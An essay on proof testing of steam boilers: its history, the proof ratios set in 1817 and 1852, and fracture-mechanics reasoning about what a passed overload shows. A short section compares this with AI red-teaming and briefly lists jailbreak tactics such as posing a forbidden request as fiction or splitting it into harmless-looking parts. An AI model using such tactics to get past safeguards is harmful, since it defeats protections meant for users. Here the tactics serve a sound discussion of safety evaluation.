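# Proof testing beyond operating limits: steam boilers and AI systems

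## What a proof test is and how boilers were tested

A proof test puts an object under a greater load than it will bear in service, and its survival is taken as evidence that it has strength to spare. Gunmakers tested barrels by firing oversized charges, and by the early nineteenth century engineers were testing steam boilers by pumping in cold water to well above their working pressure. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test their systems under conditions harsher than everyday use. Whether a pass can be interpreted in the same way depends on what the boiler test established, and how.

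A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Its working pressure is the highest pressure it may reach in service, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Engineers call a boiler's proof test a hydrostatic test, or in older texts a hydraulic test, because water supplies the pressure. They use cold water because a vessel full of it does far less harm when it fails than one full of steam.

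With the fire out, the crew fills the boiler to the top with water, closes the outlets and attaches a pump. A little pumping raises the pressure in a full boiler a lot, so the crew goes slowly and watches the gauge while an inspector examines the shell, the seams and the tube joints. Water beading at a joint means a leak. If a bulge remains after the pressure comes off, the metal has stretched too far to spring back, which is called permanent deformation.

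At the test pressure, the crew stops pumping and holds. In 1817 the engineer Richard Wright told a House of Commons committee on steamboat explosions that he wanted the hold to last a quarter or half an hour. He said that sudden pressure could start a flaw that caused an accident later, while sustained pressure let an observer see its effect. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822) reprints a summary of the committee's evidence. A falling gauge during the hold suggests a leak, if only in a valve. A typical modern allowance is a fall of 1.5 per cent in four hours with the boiler at its design pressure.

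The inspector then accepts the boiler, orders a repair or lowers the working pressure. Suppose a boiler meant to work at 100 psi is being tested to 150 psi and begins to deform at 140. The inspector stops there. If nobody can repair the boiler at once, one established rule allows a second test to 20 psi below the stopping point, or 120 psi. If the boiler holds at 120, its new working pressure is two-thirds of that, or 80 psi, and someone has to reset the safety valves to match.

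### Proof ratio, factor of safety and margin

The proof ratio, the factor of safety and the margin of safety are easy to confuse. A boiler might have a working pressure of 100 psi, a test pressure of 150 psi and a calculated bursting pressure of 500 psi. Its proof ratio, the test load divided by the highest permitted service load, is 1.5. Its factor of safety, the calculated failure load divided by the same permitted load, is 5. Its margin of safety is the amount by which the load that would actually cause failure exceeds the load the boiler actually meets.

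The calculated 500 comes from a formula and a drawing. According to HSE's *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* (2020), a literature review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the simple Barlow formula is accurate enough for an intact cylinder:

burst pressure = 2 × tensile strength × wall thickness ÷ diameter

A shell 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron plate that tears at a stress of 42,000 psi, has a calculated bursting pressure of 500 psi. The 42,000 psi figure was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the calculation makes no allowance for rivet holes.

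Surviving the test shows that this boiler could hold 150 psi on that day, but it does not confirm the calculated bursting pressure. If the plate had been only 0.08 inch thick, the same formula would have given a bursting pressure of 160 psi, and the boiler would still have passed. The test therefore shows that the margin above the working pressure is at least 50 psi, but not how much larger it is. If a boiler would in fact burst at 300 psi and its owner never runs it above 90, it has a margin of 210 psi that appears neither on the drawing nor in the test record.

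A vessel's calculated strength can be too high or too low. The 1817 committee considered the case of a cast-iron boiler that had exploded at a London sugar house. According to the evidence Partington printed, the makers were asked for a boiler that would withstand 100 psi, and nobody meant to work it above 45. John Richter, a sugar refiner who visited the ruins every day, found that the lower part of the dome was seven-sixteenths of an inch thick, but that the casting was less than an eighth of an inch thick at one of the places where it must have burst. Conversely, HSE describes propane tanks whose steel plate came from the mill 27 per cent stronger than required, so a calculation based on the specified minimum would have understated their strength.

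### From three times the working pressure to one and a half

The Commons committee met because a steamboat boiler had exploded at Norwich. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives the death toll as eleven. The boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder with one end replaced in cast iron. About two dozen witnesses appeared, most of them engineers. Several described a proof test as ordinary practice, but they differed widely on how much pressure to apply.

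| Witness in 1817, from Partington | Rule or practice | Proof ratio |
|---|---|---|
| George Dodd, civil engineer | Load the valves to no more than half the pressure tried | at least 2 |
| Josias Jessop, civil engineer | Two or three times; for example, prove to 150 psi and work at 50 | 2 to 3 |
| John Braithwaite, engineer | Three times the intended pressure | 3 |
| Thomas Lean, inspector of Cornish mine engines | Prove to 300 psi, work at 40 | 7.5 |
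| Andrew Vivian, Cornish miner and engineer | Ten or twelve times the pressure required | 10 to 12 |

A higher ratio of proof pressure to working pressure demonstrates a larger minimum margin, but Timothy Bramah warned the committee that the test could injure the boiler. He said that a boiler prepared for 100 psi and strained to 200 might afterwards break at 40, and he wanted a proof load that was small compared with the pressure the boiler could bear. Lean answered, in effect, that his 300 psi did no injury. Neither offered measurements, and they may both have been right about the boilers they knew, since whether a proof at 7.5 times the working pressure ruins a boiler depends on how thick its shell is.

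The committee recommended that an inspector set the pressure at which the safety valves opened, and that this pressure not exceed one-third of the proof pressure or one-sixth of the pressure which "by calculation" the boiler could sustain. A boiler working at 40 psi would have to pass a test at 120 psi and have a calculated strength of at least 240 psi. The test catches mistakes such as a bad casting, while the calculation catches a design with too little metal. When Marten summarised the committee's advice half a century later in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), he kept the one-third limit but left out the one-sixth limit.

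Early engineering manuals also gave the figure as three. Thomas Tredgold's *The steam engine* reports an almost universal view that a boiler should bear three times the pressure on the valve "without injury". Tredgold called the amount a matter of opinion, based on past accidents, and thought twice the pressure was appropriate for ordinary low-pressure boilers. He wanted a margin because the valves might fail. He saw no need for one where the load could not rise uncontrollably, as when atmospheric pressure pushes inward on an empty boiler.

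The U.S. Congress fixed much lower ratios in the Steamboat Act of 1852. Inspectors had to test every passenger steamer's boilers before use and once a year afterwards. They tested high-pressure boilers at 1.5 times the working pressure (the Act gave the ratio as 165 to 110). They allowed a low-pressure boiler to work at three-quarters of the pressure it had withstood, a ratio of 1.33, or at less if they distrusted its construction or material. They could also depart from these rules for some older boilers, but the working pressure could never exceed the test pressure. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, counts the Act's new inspection service among the radical changes the Act brought to the western rivers. The service needed equipment quickly, and in December 1852 Scientific American's *Hydraulic Pumps* reported that 36 sets of test pumps were under construction at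 the Washington Navy Yard.

The statute does not explain why it set the test ratio at 1.5 when British engineers had asked for 3. Its other requirements are probably part of the reason. Congress set the 110 psi limit for a standard boiler, 42 inches in diameter and made of inspected iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, and told inspectors to rate all other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with that one. The Barlow example above uses the same dimensions, so iron with a tensile strength of 42,000 psi would give a factor of safety of about 4.5 at the permitted pressure. Inspectors also checked dimensions, material and workmanship, so the overload test no longer had to provide all the assurance of safety.

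The ratio of 1.5 is still in use. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), as reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature, requires testers to raise the pressure gradually to at least one and a half times the maximum allowable working pressure. No part may be stressed above 90 per cent of its yield strength, the stress at which permanent deformation begins, and this limit addresses Bramah's objection. The code doesn't require a close inspection for leaks at the test pressure. The crew may then lower the pressure to the working value and hold it there while the inspector examines the boiler. The Wisconsin text carries no edition date, so a designer would need to check the figure in the current edition (ASME, 2025). The rule on water temperature has reversed since 1852, when Congress set a maximum of 60°F for testing low-pressure boilers. The Wisconsin text sets a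 minimum of 70°F, because cold steel is more likely to snap.

Pressure vessels that are not boilers follow other rules. HSE puts their test pressure at no less than 1.3 times the working pressure. The main ASME code for such vessels allowed designers to use 1/5 of the metal's tensile strength before 1951, apart from a wartime relaxation to save material. The limit then rose to 1/4, and after 1999 to 1/3.5. Current European rules allow 1/2.4. The factor of safety can therefore change independently of the test ratio, so two vessels can pass a test at the same ratio and burst at very different pressures.

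American engineers also use "proof test" more narrowly. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), a comparison of ASME codes, treats pressure testing and proof testing under separate headings. When the strength of a boiler part cannot be calculated with reasonable accuracy, the manufacturer must build a full-sized sample and proof test it to find its permissible pressure. The relevant meaning for the comparison with AI is the older, wider one, which includes the routine overload of every finished boiler.

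### The safety valve

A test at 150 psi is little evidence that a boiler can safely run at 200. A safety valve keeps the service pressure below the tested value. It is a disc that covers an opening in the boiler and is held down by a weight or spring. Steam pushes the disc upward with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the opening. If the area is 3 square inches and the load is 300 pounds, the valve lifts at 100 psi and steam escapes until the pressure drops. This works because, as Marten observed, the pressure usually climbs gradually before an explosion and only the bursting is sudden.

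Adding weight to the valve raises the limit, and some people did this deliberately. The committee heard of a man who sat on a valve to get a good start and surprise the onlookers, and blew up the boiler. According to Braithwaite, the operators at the sugar house doubled the valve's load from 45 psi to 90 with the mercury pressure gauge plugged. In Hansard, the member of parliament Mr. Curwen blamed the Norwich explosion on the valve alone, while the committee blamed both the valve and the boiler's materials. Valves could also fail through neglect. A spindle left alone for a week might corrode and stick, so Henry Maudslay, who built steamboat engines, fitted a cord like a bell-pull so that the engine-man could lift the valve every hour.

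Many witnesses therefore wanted a second valve, locked away from the engine-man, and the committee adopted the idea along with a penalty for adding weight. In 1852 Congress let inspectors take one valve entirely out of the crew's control. It also required high-pressure boilers to have soft-alloy plugs, designed to melt and release steam at about the temperature corresponding to the highest permitted pressure. Overloading still remained common. Of the 649 explosions to which Marten could assign a cause, he attributed 137, about a fifth, to excess pressure from wedged or overweighted valves and similar carelessness, though he warned that many of the recorded causes were doubtless wrong.

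Even a sound relief valve lets pressure rise somewhat above the working value, because steam or gas needs time to escape. According to an HSE review, the ASME rules allow a vessel to reach 110 per cent of its working pressure with a single relief valve, and 121 per cent in a fire. A test at 130 per cent is therefore only 1.07 times the pressure allowed in a fire. A valve also does not stop the vessel itself from weakening. In one fire experiment in the same review, a propane tank whose wall had passed 700°C tore open at a pressure too low to lift its relief valve.

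### Language models, agents and stress tests

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting how passages in a very large body of writing continue. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model outputs a proposed action, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task ends. With tools, a model's mistake can do damage without a person acting on it first.

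Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls that developers use to stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers test them by red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to make the system misbehave. A tester may present a forbidden request as fiction, split it into several innocent-looking questions or try thousands of rewordings. Red-teaming is one kind of stress test, which puts a system under conditions harsher than expected use. Other stress tests feed the system extreme inputs, or change the model's weights and observe how the altered copy behaves.

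After such a test, a developer has to decide whether to release the system to a public that will try far more inputs than testers could. A boiler inspector testing at 150 psi can conclude that ordinary use lies below the breaking point, because he can read the load off a gauge and compare it with a calculated bursting pressure. A developer would like to conclude the same when safeguards hold against testers who pushed harder than users will, but red-teaming has no agreed equivalent of the gauge or the calculated pressure. A pass may mean only that these testers, in the time they had, did not find a request that would have worked.

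## Why surviving an overload says something about later safety

When a boiler has passed a test at 150 psi, engineers can use fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks make solid materials fail, to judge whether it will hold 100 psi for years to come. Passing the test limits how large a crack the boiler can still contain, and therefore how soon a crack could become dangerous.

### How an overload limits crack size

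Pressure inside a cylinder pulls on the wall, and the stress in the wall is that force divided by the area of metal resisting it. The Barlow formula gives a stress of 8,400 psi in the wall of the 42-inch boiler at its working pressure of 100 psi, and 12,600 psi at the test pressure of 150 psi. The plate tears at 42,000 psi, so a sound shell would pass the test easily, and a boiler that fails almost certainly has a defect.

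A crack is the most dangerous kind of defect because stress concentrates at its tip. Engineers measure the concentration by the stress intensity, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the surrounding metal and a is the size of the crack, measured as its depth if it runs in from the surface. Y, usually near 1, accounts for the crack's shape and position. Tiffany and Lorenz (1964) explained in *An Investigation of Low-Cycle Fatigue Failures Using Applied Fracture Mechanics* that K alone is enough to describe the stresses near a crack tip, because they always follow the same pattern and K determines how high they are. They worked at Boeing on a US Air Force contract to study why high-strength pressure vessels broke after only a few loading cycles.

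When K reaches a critical value, the crack runs through the metal and the part breaks. Engineers call this value the fracture toughness and measure it by pulling cracked specimens until they fail. Setting K equal to the toughness and solving for a gives the critical crack size, the smallest crack that will run at a given stress:

critical crack size = (1/π) × (toughness ÷ Yσ)²

The critical crack size is inversely proportional to the square of the stress, so doubling the stress cuts it to a quarter. Testing at 1.5 times the working pressure divides it by 1.5², or 2.25. Any crack larger than this reduced size would have broken the boiler during the test. If the boiler survives, its largest remaining crack is therefore at most 1/2.25, or 44 per cent, of the size that would break it in service. Toughness and Y cancel out of this ratio if they are the same in the test and in service, so an inspector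 could calculate the percentage without knowing either. Tiffany and Lorenz wrote the general rule as 1/α², where α is the proof ratio. At their example ratio of 1.4, the largest surviving crack is at most 51 per cent of the critical size.

Suppose a thick-walled vessel would fail in service once a crack reached a depth of 18 mm. If it survives a test at 1.5 times the working pressure, it has no crack deeper than 8 mm, so a crack must grow at least 10 mm before the vessel fails in service. If cracks in this metal and this service never grow faster than 1 mm a year, the vessel will last at least ten years. It may last much longer, because its deepest crack may be only 1 mm, or it may have no cracks.

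The same arithmetic applies to the ratios that nineteenth-century engineers argued over.

| Proof ratio | Who wanted it | Largest surviving crack, as a share of critical | In the 18 mm vessel | Minimum life at 1 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | Congress in 1852, low-pressure boilers | 56% | 10.1 mm | 7.9 years |
| 1.5 | Congress in 1852, high-pressure boilers | 44% | 8 mm | 10 years |
| 2 | Tredgold, ordinary low-pressure boilers | 25% | 4.5 mm | 13.5 years |
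| 3 | The Commons committee of 1817 | 11% | 2 mm | 16 years |

Doubling the ratio from 1.5 to 3 adds only six years in this example, although it doubles the strain on the boiler. The example slightly understates the benefit of higher ratios, because small cracks usually grow more slowly than large ones. The formula holds only while the metal as a whole stays elastic, and in a weak boiler it might not at three times the working pressure.

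### From practice to calculation

The witnesses of 1817 could not have drawn up that table. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994), a review for NASA, dates the first quantitative interpretation of a passed test to 1959. Before then, testers overloaded structures to expose bad material and workmanship, but could not calculate what survival implied about later use. Nineteenth-century inspectors relied on the relation between stress and crack size but could not calculate with it, which is one reason competent engineers recommended ratios anywhere from 2 to 12.

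Tiffany and Masters (1965) published the calculation some years later in *Applied Fracture Mechanics*, which discussed the proof test as a way to determine the size of the largest flaw that a pressure vessel could contain at the start of its life. According to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, part of an online handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, engineers first applied the method to rocket motor cases and tanks after many launch failures at Cape Canaveral. The Air Force adopted the method partly because its other inspection tools could not reliably find cracks close to the critical size.

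Pipeline operators had good results from overload tests even before the theory existed. Oil & Gas Journal's *HYDROSTATIC TESTING-1* (2000) recounts how the gas company Texas Eastern took over pipelines from the Second World War that often failed in service because of manufacturing defects. In the early 1950s, on the advice of Battelle Laboratories, the company tested them with water pressure that stressed the pipe up to or slightly beyond its specified yield strength. The pipe broke hundreds of times during testing, but afterwards no manufacturing defect caused a failure in service. The company had no untested pipeline for comparison, but the change was abrupt. By the late 1960s, an industry committee had records of thousands of miles of tested pipe with the same result, and it used these records to set a standard ratio of 1.25 for gas pipelines.

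A full calculation must also allow for cracks growing faster as they get deeper. AFGROW's *Examples* works through a steel vessel 40 inches across with a wall 0.4 inch thick, which undergoes five pressure cycles a day, up to 2,000 psi, and one proof test a year. The engineer works backwards from the crack that causes failure. That crack is 0.4 inch deep, because a crack that penetrates the wall immediately becomes long enough to run. The last 0.048 inch of growth takes about 70 days, while 0.036 inch of growth earlier takes 319. A crack 0.245 inch deep would take a year to reach failure, and one 0.20 inch deep would take two. To guarantee a year of service with a safety factor of two, the test must therefore break any vessel with a crack deeper than 0.20 inch. In this example, that requires a proof pressure about 1.6 times the working pressure.

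Such calculations use growth rates from small laboratory specimens, which might behave differently from a real vessel. To check this, Tiffany and Lorenz made six steel tanks, each 17 inches in diameter, and cut flaws of known size into them. They burst two and loaded the other four repeatedly until they failed. The results agreed with the specimen data well enough that Tiffany and Lorenz concluded the data applied to pressure vessels. Six tanks are a small sample, and because all were made of one steel, the agreement may not hold for other metals.

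### Why tougher metal can mislead, and why some parts are tested cold

When estimating the largest crack that could have survived a proof test, the safe assumption is that the metal is tougher than average, because a tougher plate can pass with a larger crack in it. Engineers usually assume the opposite to be safe. Suppose the 8 mm limit in the earlier example came from the average toughness of the steel, but the crack lay in a patch 30 per cent tougher. Critical crack size varies with the square of toughness, so a crack of 13.5 mm could have survived. If that crack then spread into metal of average toughness, where 18 mm is critical, it could grow only 4.5 mm more before the plate failed, and the guaranteed ten years would shrink to four and a half.

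The danger comes from variation in toughness within the vessel. If the whole plate were 30 per cent tougher, the critical size in service would rise in step and the 44 per cent rule would still hold. To allow for variation, Chell and colleagues describe using the highest plausible toughness to find the surviving crack and the lowest plausible toughness to find the crack that breaks the part in service. They note that these two pessimistic assumptions together can use up most of the calculated margin. Analysts often use one consistent value instead, which Chell and colleagues consider justifiable if the metal does not vary much where the crack would grow.

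US military guidance, as quoted in AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, requires an approved upper bound on toughness. The handbook adds that the standard tables for aerospace metals give only averages and ranges for toughness, which lack the statistical reliability of the tables' other strength figures, so a designer and the purchasing agency may have to agree on how to estimate the bound. *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance*, a guide by Goyal, Rome and other engineers at the Aerospace Corporation and NASA, recommends using 1.3 times the toughness where no upper bound is available. The 30 per cent allowance in the example above is therefore realistic.

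Some steels and titanium alloys lose toughness when they are cold, so chilling a part before the test makes it break at smaller cracks. Any crack that survives the test must be smaller still. If cooling reduced the toughness of the 18 mm vessel by a fifth, the same overload would leave no crack deeper than 5.1 mm, instead of 8 mm. Once the vessel was back at its working temperature, a crack of that depth would have almost 13 mm to grow.

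Testers can also get the same assurance from a smaller overload by testing in the cold. In one of the AFGROW examples, the test must find any crack larger than 0.05 inch at the edge of a hole. This takes a stress 1.23 times the operating stress at room temperature, but only 1.08 times at −40°F.

The Air Force cold-tested the F-111, a bomber whose wings had highly stressed steel fittings. Goyal and colleagues note that one crashed in the late 1960s after only about a hundred hours of operation. Testers cooled an F-111 to −40°F and bent its wings upward, and they repeated the test after every 1,000 flight hours. They were looking for forging defects in the steel that repeated loading might have enlarged.

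Cold testing adds little for aluminium alloys, because their toughness hardly changes with temperature. It also breaks more parts, including some that would have lasted their whole service life. A boiler works hot, so a cold test could destroy a shell that was strong enough for its job. The modern code therefore sets a minimum water temperature for the test.

### What a pass does to the odds

The fracture calculation follows the worst crack that could remain, but an owner of many boilers might prefer to know how many are likely to fail. A boiler's strength can be expressed as the pressure that would burst it, in multiples of the working pressure. If these strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a test at 1.5 times the working pressure removes every boiler with a strength below 1.5, which is 2.3 per cent of the total.

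Suppose every boiler later loses 40 per cent of its strength to wear. A boiler will then fail at its working pressure if its original strength was below 1.67 times that pressure (1 ÷ 0.6). Out of 1,000 untested boilers, 48 fall below that line. Testing would have caught 23 of them, leaving 25 to fail among the 977 that passed. The chance of failure is therefore about 2.6 per cent for a boiler that passed the test and 4.8 per cent for an untested one.

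| Strength lost since the test | Untested boilers that fail at working pressure | Tested boilers that fail at working pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 0 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 40% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 13.9% |

A boiler that survives a test at 1.5 times its working pressure can lose just under a third of its strength and still hold its working pressure. The same limit appears in the fracture argument, where a crack that grows from 8 mm to 18 mm reduces the vessel's strength from 1.5 times the working pressure to exactly the working pressure. The benefit of the test fades quickly when the loss exceeds a third. At a loss of 50 per cent, most failures occur in boilers that were not unusually weak to begin with.

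A tougher test would prevent more failures in service but destroy more boilers. With a proof ratio of 2, no boiler that passed would fail after losing 40 per cent of its strength, but 159 of the original 1,000 would fail the test. That is 136 more than with a ratio of 1.5, and of those, 25 would have failed in service and the other 111 would have survived. Whether the tougher test is worthwhile depends on what an explosion costs compared with a new boiler. Chell and colleagues recommend choosing the proof load by weighing failures in the test against failures in service. They find this statistical approach more useful than the worst-case calculation, but warn that it needs far more data, including the distribution of crack sizes, which engineers seldom have. The bell curve used here is also an assumption, and real boilers with a few very bad castings might have a much longer tail of weak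 boilers.

Surviving ordinary service is also evidence of later safety, but it is harder to interpret than surviving a deliberate test. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) models a structure exposed to uncertain loads from its environment. Five years of survival raise the structure's estimated reliability, partly because a weak structure would probably have failed by then. But surviving an especially heavy load in the fifth year lowers the estimate slightly, because the load is evidence of a harsh site, where more heavy loads may follow, as well as of a strong structure. A proof test doesn't have this problem because the tester chooses the load, so its size is no evidence about future loads in service.

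### Five premises

Treating a survived overload as evidence of later safety depends on five premises. None of them is specific to metal, so one can ask whether they hold for AI systems as well as for boilers.

1. Ordered load: an item that survives a higher load would survive every lower one.
2. Coverage: the test reaches every place where the item could fail.
3. Same mechanism: the test would break the item in the way that service would break it.
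4. Persistence: the strength shown in the test remains, or declines at a known rate.
5. Limited service load: the load in service stays below the load in the test.

Boilers satisfy the premise of ordered load because a crack's stress intensity, K, is proportional to stress. A crack that does not run at 150 psi has a lower K at 100 psi, so it cannot run there either. The exception is a crack that the test enlarges. In ductile metal, which stretches before it breaks, a crack can tear forward a little under rising load without running. NASA's *Proof test criteria for thin walled pressure vessels* reports significant growth of this kind in aluminium specimens at temperatures from 72°F down to −423°F. If the test stops just before the crack would have run, the part passes with a larger crack than it had at the start.

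A pipe can fail at a lower pressure than it has already survived, which pipeline engineers call a pressure reversal. Oil & Gas Journal describes an experiment in which researchers cut six flaws of equal length but different depths into one piece of pipe, then raised the pressure until the deepest flaw failed. By then, the second-deepest flaw had torn until it was deeper than the failed one had been at the start. If the researchers had been able to load the pipe again, this flaw would probably have failed at a lower pressure than it had just survived.

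Reversals large enough to matter are rare. In the journal's analysis of one pipeline test, a reversal of 1 per cent was expected about once in 15 pressurisations, and one of 3 per cent about once in 1,000. A pipe that had passed at 1.25 times its operating pressure would need a reversal of 20 per cent to fail in service. These frequencies come from a single pipeline, and the journal also records a reversal of 62 per cent on the fifth cycle of a test. Timothy Bramah's 1817 example, a fall from 200 psi to 40, would be a reversal of 80 per cent, which is extreme compared with the pipeline evidence. *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing* also finds that a reversal is extremely unlikely to endanger a pipeline, and that a larger gap between test and operating pressure makes this even less likely.

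Water pressure acts on the whole shell at once, so it loads every crack, including those that no inspector has found. The critical crack size varies with the toughness of the welds, plates and forgings, but Tiffany and Lorenz pointed out that the largest crack that can survive the test is the same percentage of the critical size everywhere in the vessel. A single test pressure therefore applies to the whole vessel, provided that pressure is what loads it in service.

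Some places in a part may be under more stress in use than in the test if service adds loads that the test does not apply. Rocket engine parts, for example, face severe heating at start-up that testers cannot easily reproduce with pressure. Goyal and colleagues say that a proof test is rarely enough to find the dangerous flaws in spinning parts such as turbine wheels, and they treat it as a check on workmanship.

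Thin walls create another difficulty. A crack in quarter-inch boiler plate (about 6 mm thick) comes out the other side before it can reach a depth of 18 mm. A crack that stops just short of the other side might pass the test without leaking, then need only slight growth to break through. According to Goyal and colleagues, the proof ratio needed to exclude such cracks in thin-walled structures is usually unreasonably high. They add that engineers may not rely on this reasoning to verify the safe life of certain space hardware, including metallic pressure vessels. Inspection may be better where instruments can find the cracks. According to Oil & Gas Journal, it is usually preferable for pipelines in service, since a device travelling through the pipe can find some defects too small for a water test to break.

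Treating a passed test as evidence of later safety assumes that the part would fail by the same mechanism in the test as in service, which explains some otherwise odd tests. When repairs left hydrogen trapped in the landing gear of the C-141, a military transport aircraft, a brief overload would have been little use, because hydrogen cracks steel slowly under a steady load. According to AFGROW's table of aircraft tests, the Air Force instead loaded the gear continuously for 500 hours, long enough for any cracks to start and grow to failure. A test can differ from service and still provide good evidence if the difference makes fracture easier, as when steel is tested colder than it will be in use. Passing a warm test is weaker evidence for steel that will work in the cold, where it may be much less tough. Similarly, a water test cannot show how a boiler's plates will behave when they overheat.

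A test result from one day applies to the following years only if the strength it showed persists. Tiffany and Lorenz unintentionally showed why this persistence has to be a separate premise. Before cutting flaws into their six tanks, they tested each one at 3,750 psi, a higher pressure than they expected the tanks to hold with the flaws. The tanks passed, but that was no evidence about damage that came later.

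Crack growth rates can also change. While testing notched steel specimens, Tiffany and Lorenz suspected that humidity was affecting their results, so they wrapped some of the specimens in moist cloth. Those lasted less than a tenth as many cycles. If a similar change made cracks in the 18 mm vessel grow at 10 mm a year instead of 1, the guaranteed ten years would become one. Engineers allow for this by adding a safety factor and repeating the test. Goyal and colleagues say that the proof load can be set so that the largest surviving flaw would last four times the service life. Under that rule, the ten-year vessel would have a service life of two and a half years. The yearly tests that Congress required in 1852 had a similar effect, although nobody could then calculate whether a year was short enough.

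The safety valve limits the service load. If someone weighted the valve so that the 18 mm vessel worked at 20 per cent above its proper pressure, the critical crack size would fall from 18 mm to 12.5 mm. The 8 mm crack that survived the test would then have 4.5 mm left to grow instead of 10 mm, even though the pressure stayed well below the test value. Lowering the load has the opposite effect. Tiffany and Lorenz calculated that, in a titanium tank tested at 1.4 times its operating stress, the worst surviving crack would cause failure after about 150 cycles. If the operator reduced the stress by a fifth after 140 cycles, the tank could take at least 120 more. *Evaluating Stability of Defects* likewise states that testing a pipeline at 1.25 times its maximum operating pressure gives adequate assurance if the operator never exceeds that maximum.

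## What the boiler test missed

Marten's record of boiler explosions gives a rough idea of how many accidents a cold pressure test could have prevented. Marten, chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands, collected reports of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. The table shows the other 649. Its last column is inferred from how the test works and is not part of his record.

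| Cause, from Marten | Explosions | Share of the 649 | Could a cold pressure test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear or corrosion | 145 | 22% | Only a repeat test, after serious damage |
| Overpressure | 137 | 21% | No |
| Faulty construction or neglected repair | 125 | 19% | Often, if the boiler was weak when new |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 | 18% | Often, since the test also puts pressure on the tubes |
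| Low water, scale or badly exposed plates | 114 | 18% | No, because heat did the damage |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 | 1% | No |

Faulty construction and collapsed tubes together account for 244 explosions, or 38 per cent of those with a known cause. A test of every new boiler would probably have prevented fewer than that, because Marten grouped neglected repairs with faulty construction and some bad designs were strong enough at first. The balloon boiler, a rounded iron vessel common in Staffordshire, had a wide bottom that sprang in and out as the pressure changed. Each movement bent the angle iron joining the bottom to the sides. At Wednesbury in 1862 this iron broke all the way round and the bottom tore off. A single overload on the new boiler would not have shown how many bends the iron could take.

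Marten thought boilers usually exploded because they had slowly become too weak for their ordinary pressure, and seldom because the pressure had risen sharply. A yearly test could catch some of these weakened boilers, but only if it came while the boiler was too weak for the test pressure and still strong enough for work. It could not catch overheating, which could soften a sound boiler within a single shift if the water ran low or scale kept it away from the plates. Marten did not sort the explosions by whether the boiler had passed a test, so nobody can calculate from his table how much testing helped.

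### Cracks hidden in the seams

Boilermakers often closed a shell with a lap joint, overlapping the edges of the plates and riveting through both layers. On 22 November 1897 a boiler with such joints burst at the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, at its usual pressure of 90 psi. American Machinist reported that the boiler was four years old, well made and well cared for. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, an inspector for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

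Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, wrote that samples cut from the plates had tested well when the boiler was built, but he mentioned no pressure test of the finished boiler. The company's chief inspector traced the explosion to a crack inside a lap joint, where the overlapping plates hid it. Allen believed such cracks started in the workshop. Rollers curved each plate but left the last five or six inches nearly straight, so workers hammered the edge down cold, which could strain the metal enough to start a crack. The crack then grew deeper as the boiler flexed under changing pressure. Hartford had found a similar crack in a plate cut from another working boiler that everyone believed was sound. The plate had no strength left for a considerable distance along the seam, and elsewhere only a thin skin of metal held it together.

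Barraclough and Gibson (1911), in *Boiler explosions as affected by unsymmetrical riveted joints*, put more of the blame on the joint itself. The two plates do not lie in one line, so tension in the shell bends the joint as well as stretching it. In a simple calculation with two equal plates, the bending raises the stress at the surface to as much as four times the average. The true figure is lower because the joint turns slightly under load, which brings the plates closer into line. The shell also flexes, or "breathes", as its pressure and temperature change, but they argued that this flexing does serious harm only where the surface stress is already unusually high.

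One of the two boilers examined had exploded on a steam tram at Burwood, in Sydney, killing two drivers. The usual calculation gave it a factor of safety of six at its working pressure of 130 psi, but used the average stress and ignored bending. Punching the rivet holes in its steel plates had also started small cracks. The other boiler was iron and had drilled holes, but its joint cracked too, so punching cannot have been the only cause.

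On 20 March 1905, a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, tore open along a lap joint, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the boiler had passed an inspector's pressure test at 150 psi in October 1891, before it left the maker's shop. Hartford published The Locomotive and had a reason to present the crack in the joint as undetectable, because its inspector had called the boiler perfectly safe twelve weeks before the explosion. But five experts at the inquest, including two state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find a crack of this kind.

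A crack too shallow to spread or leak at the test pressure can still be very long. A passage from *The Locomotive*, reprinted in *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion* (2010), describes an old fracture that investigators found after another explosion. It followed a lap joint for about five feet and met a rivet hole only at its end.

Kiefner (2007), in *Evaluating the Stability of Manufacturing and Construction Defects in Natural Gas Pipelines*, calculated how little a crack that survived a pressure test would have to grow to fail in service. The pipe was 30 inches across, with a wall 3/8 inch thick, the same thickness as the Brockton plates. A flaw 5 inches long could extend 48 per cent of the way through the wall and just survive a test at 1.25 times the operating pressure. It would fail in service once it had grown 0.06 inch deeper, to 64 per cent.

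The time a crack takes to grow that far depends on how often the pressure changes and by how much. Kiefner describes calculations for four pipelines, each tested at 1.39 times its operating pressure. The worst flaw that could survive the test would cause failure after 5 years in an oil pipeline with frequent large pressure changes, but after 171 to 414 years in three gas pipelines. The oil figure was pessimistic, since the earliest real failures of this type came after 7 years. A boiler goes from no pressure to full pressure every time someone lights the fire from cold. John Bowditch, a museum curator who wrote to warn owners of antique boilers, noted that occasional firing is therefore harder on a lap seam than continuous use.

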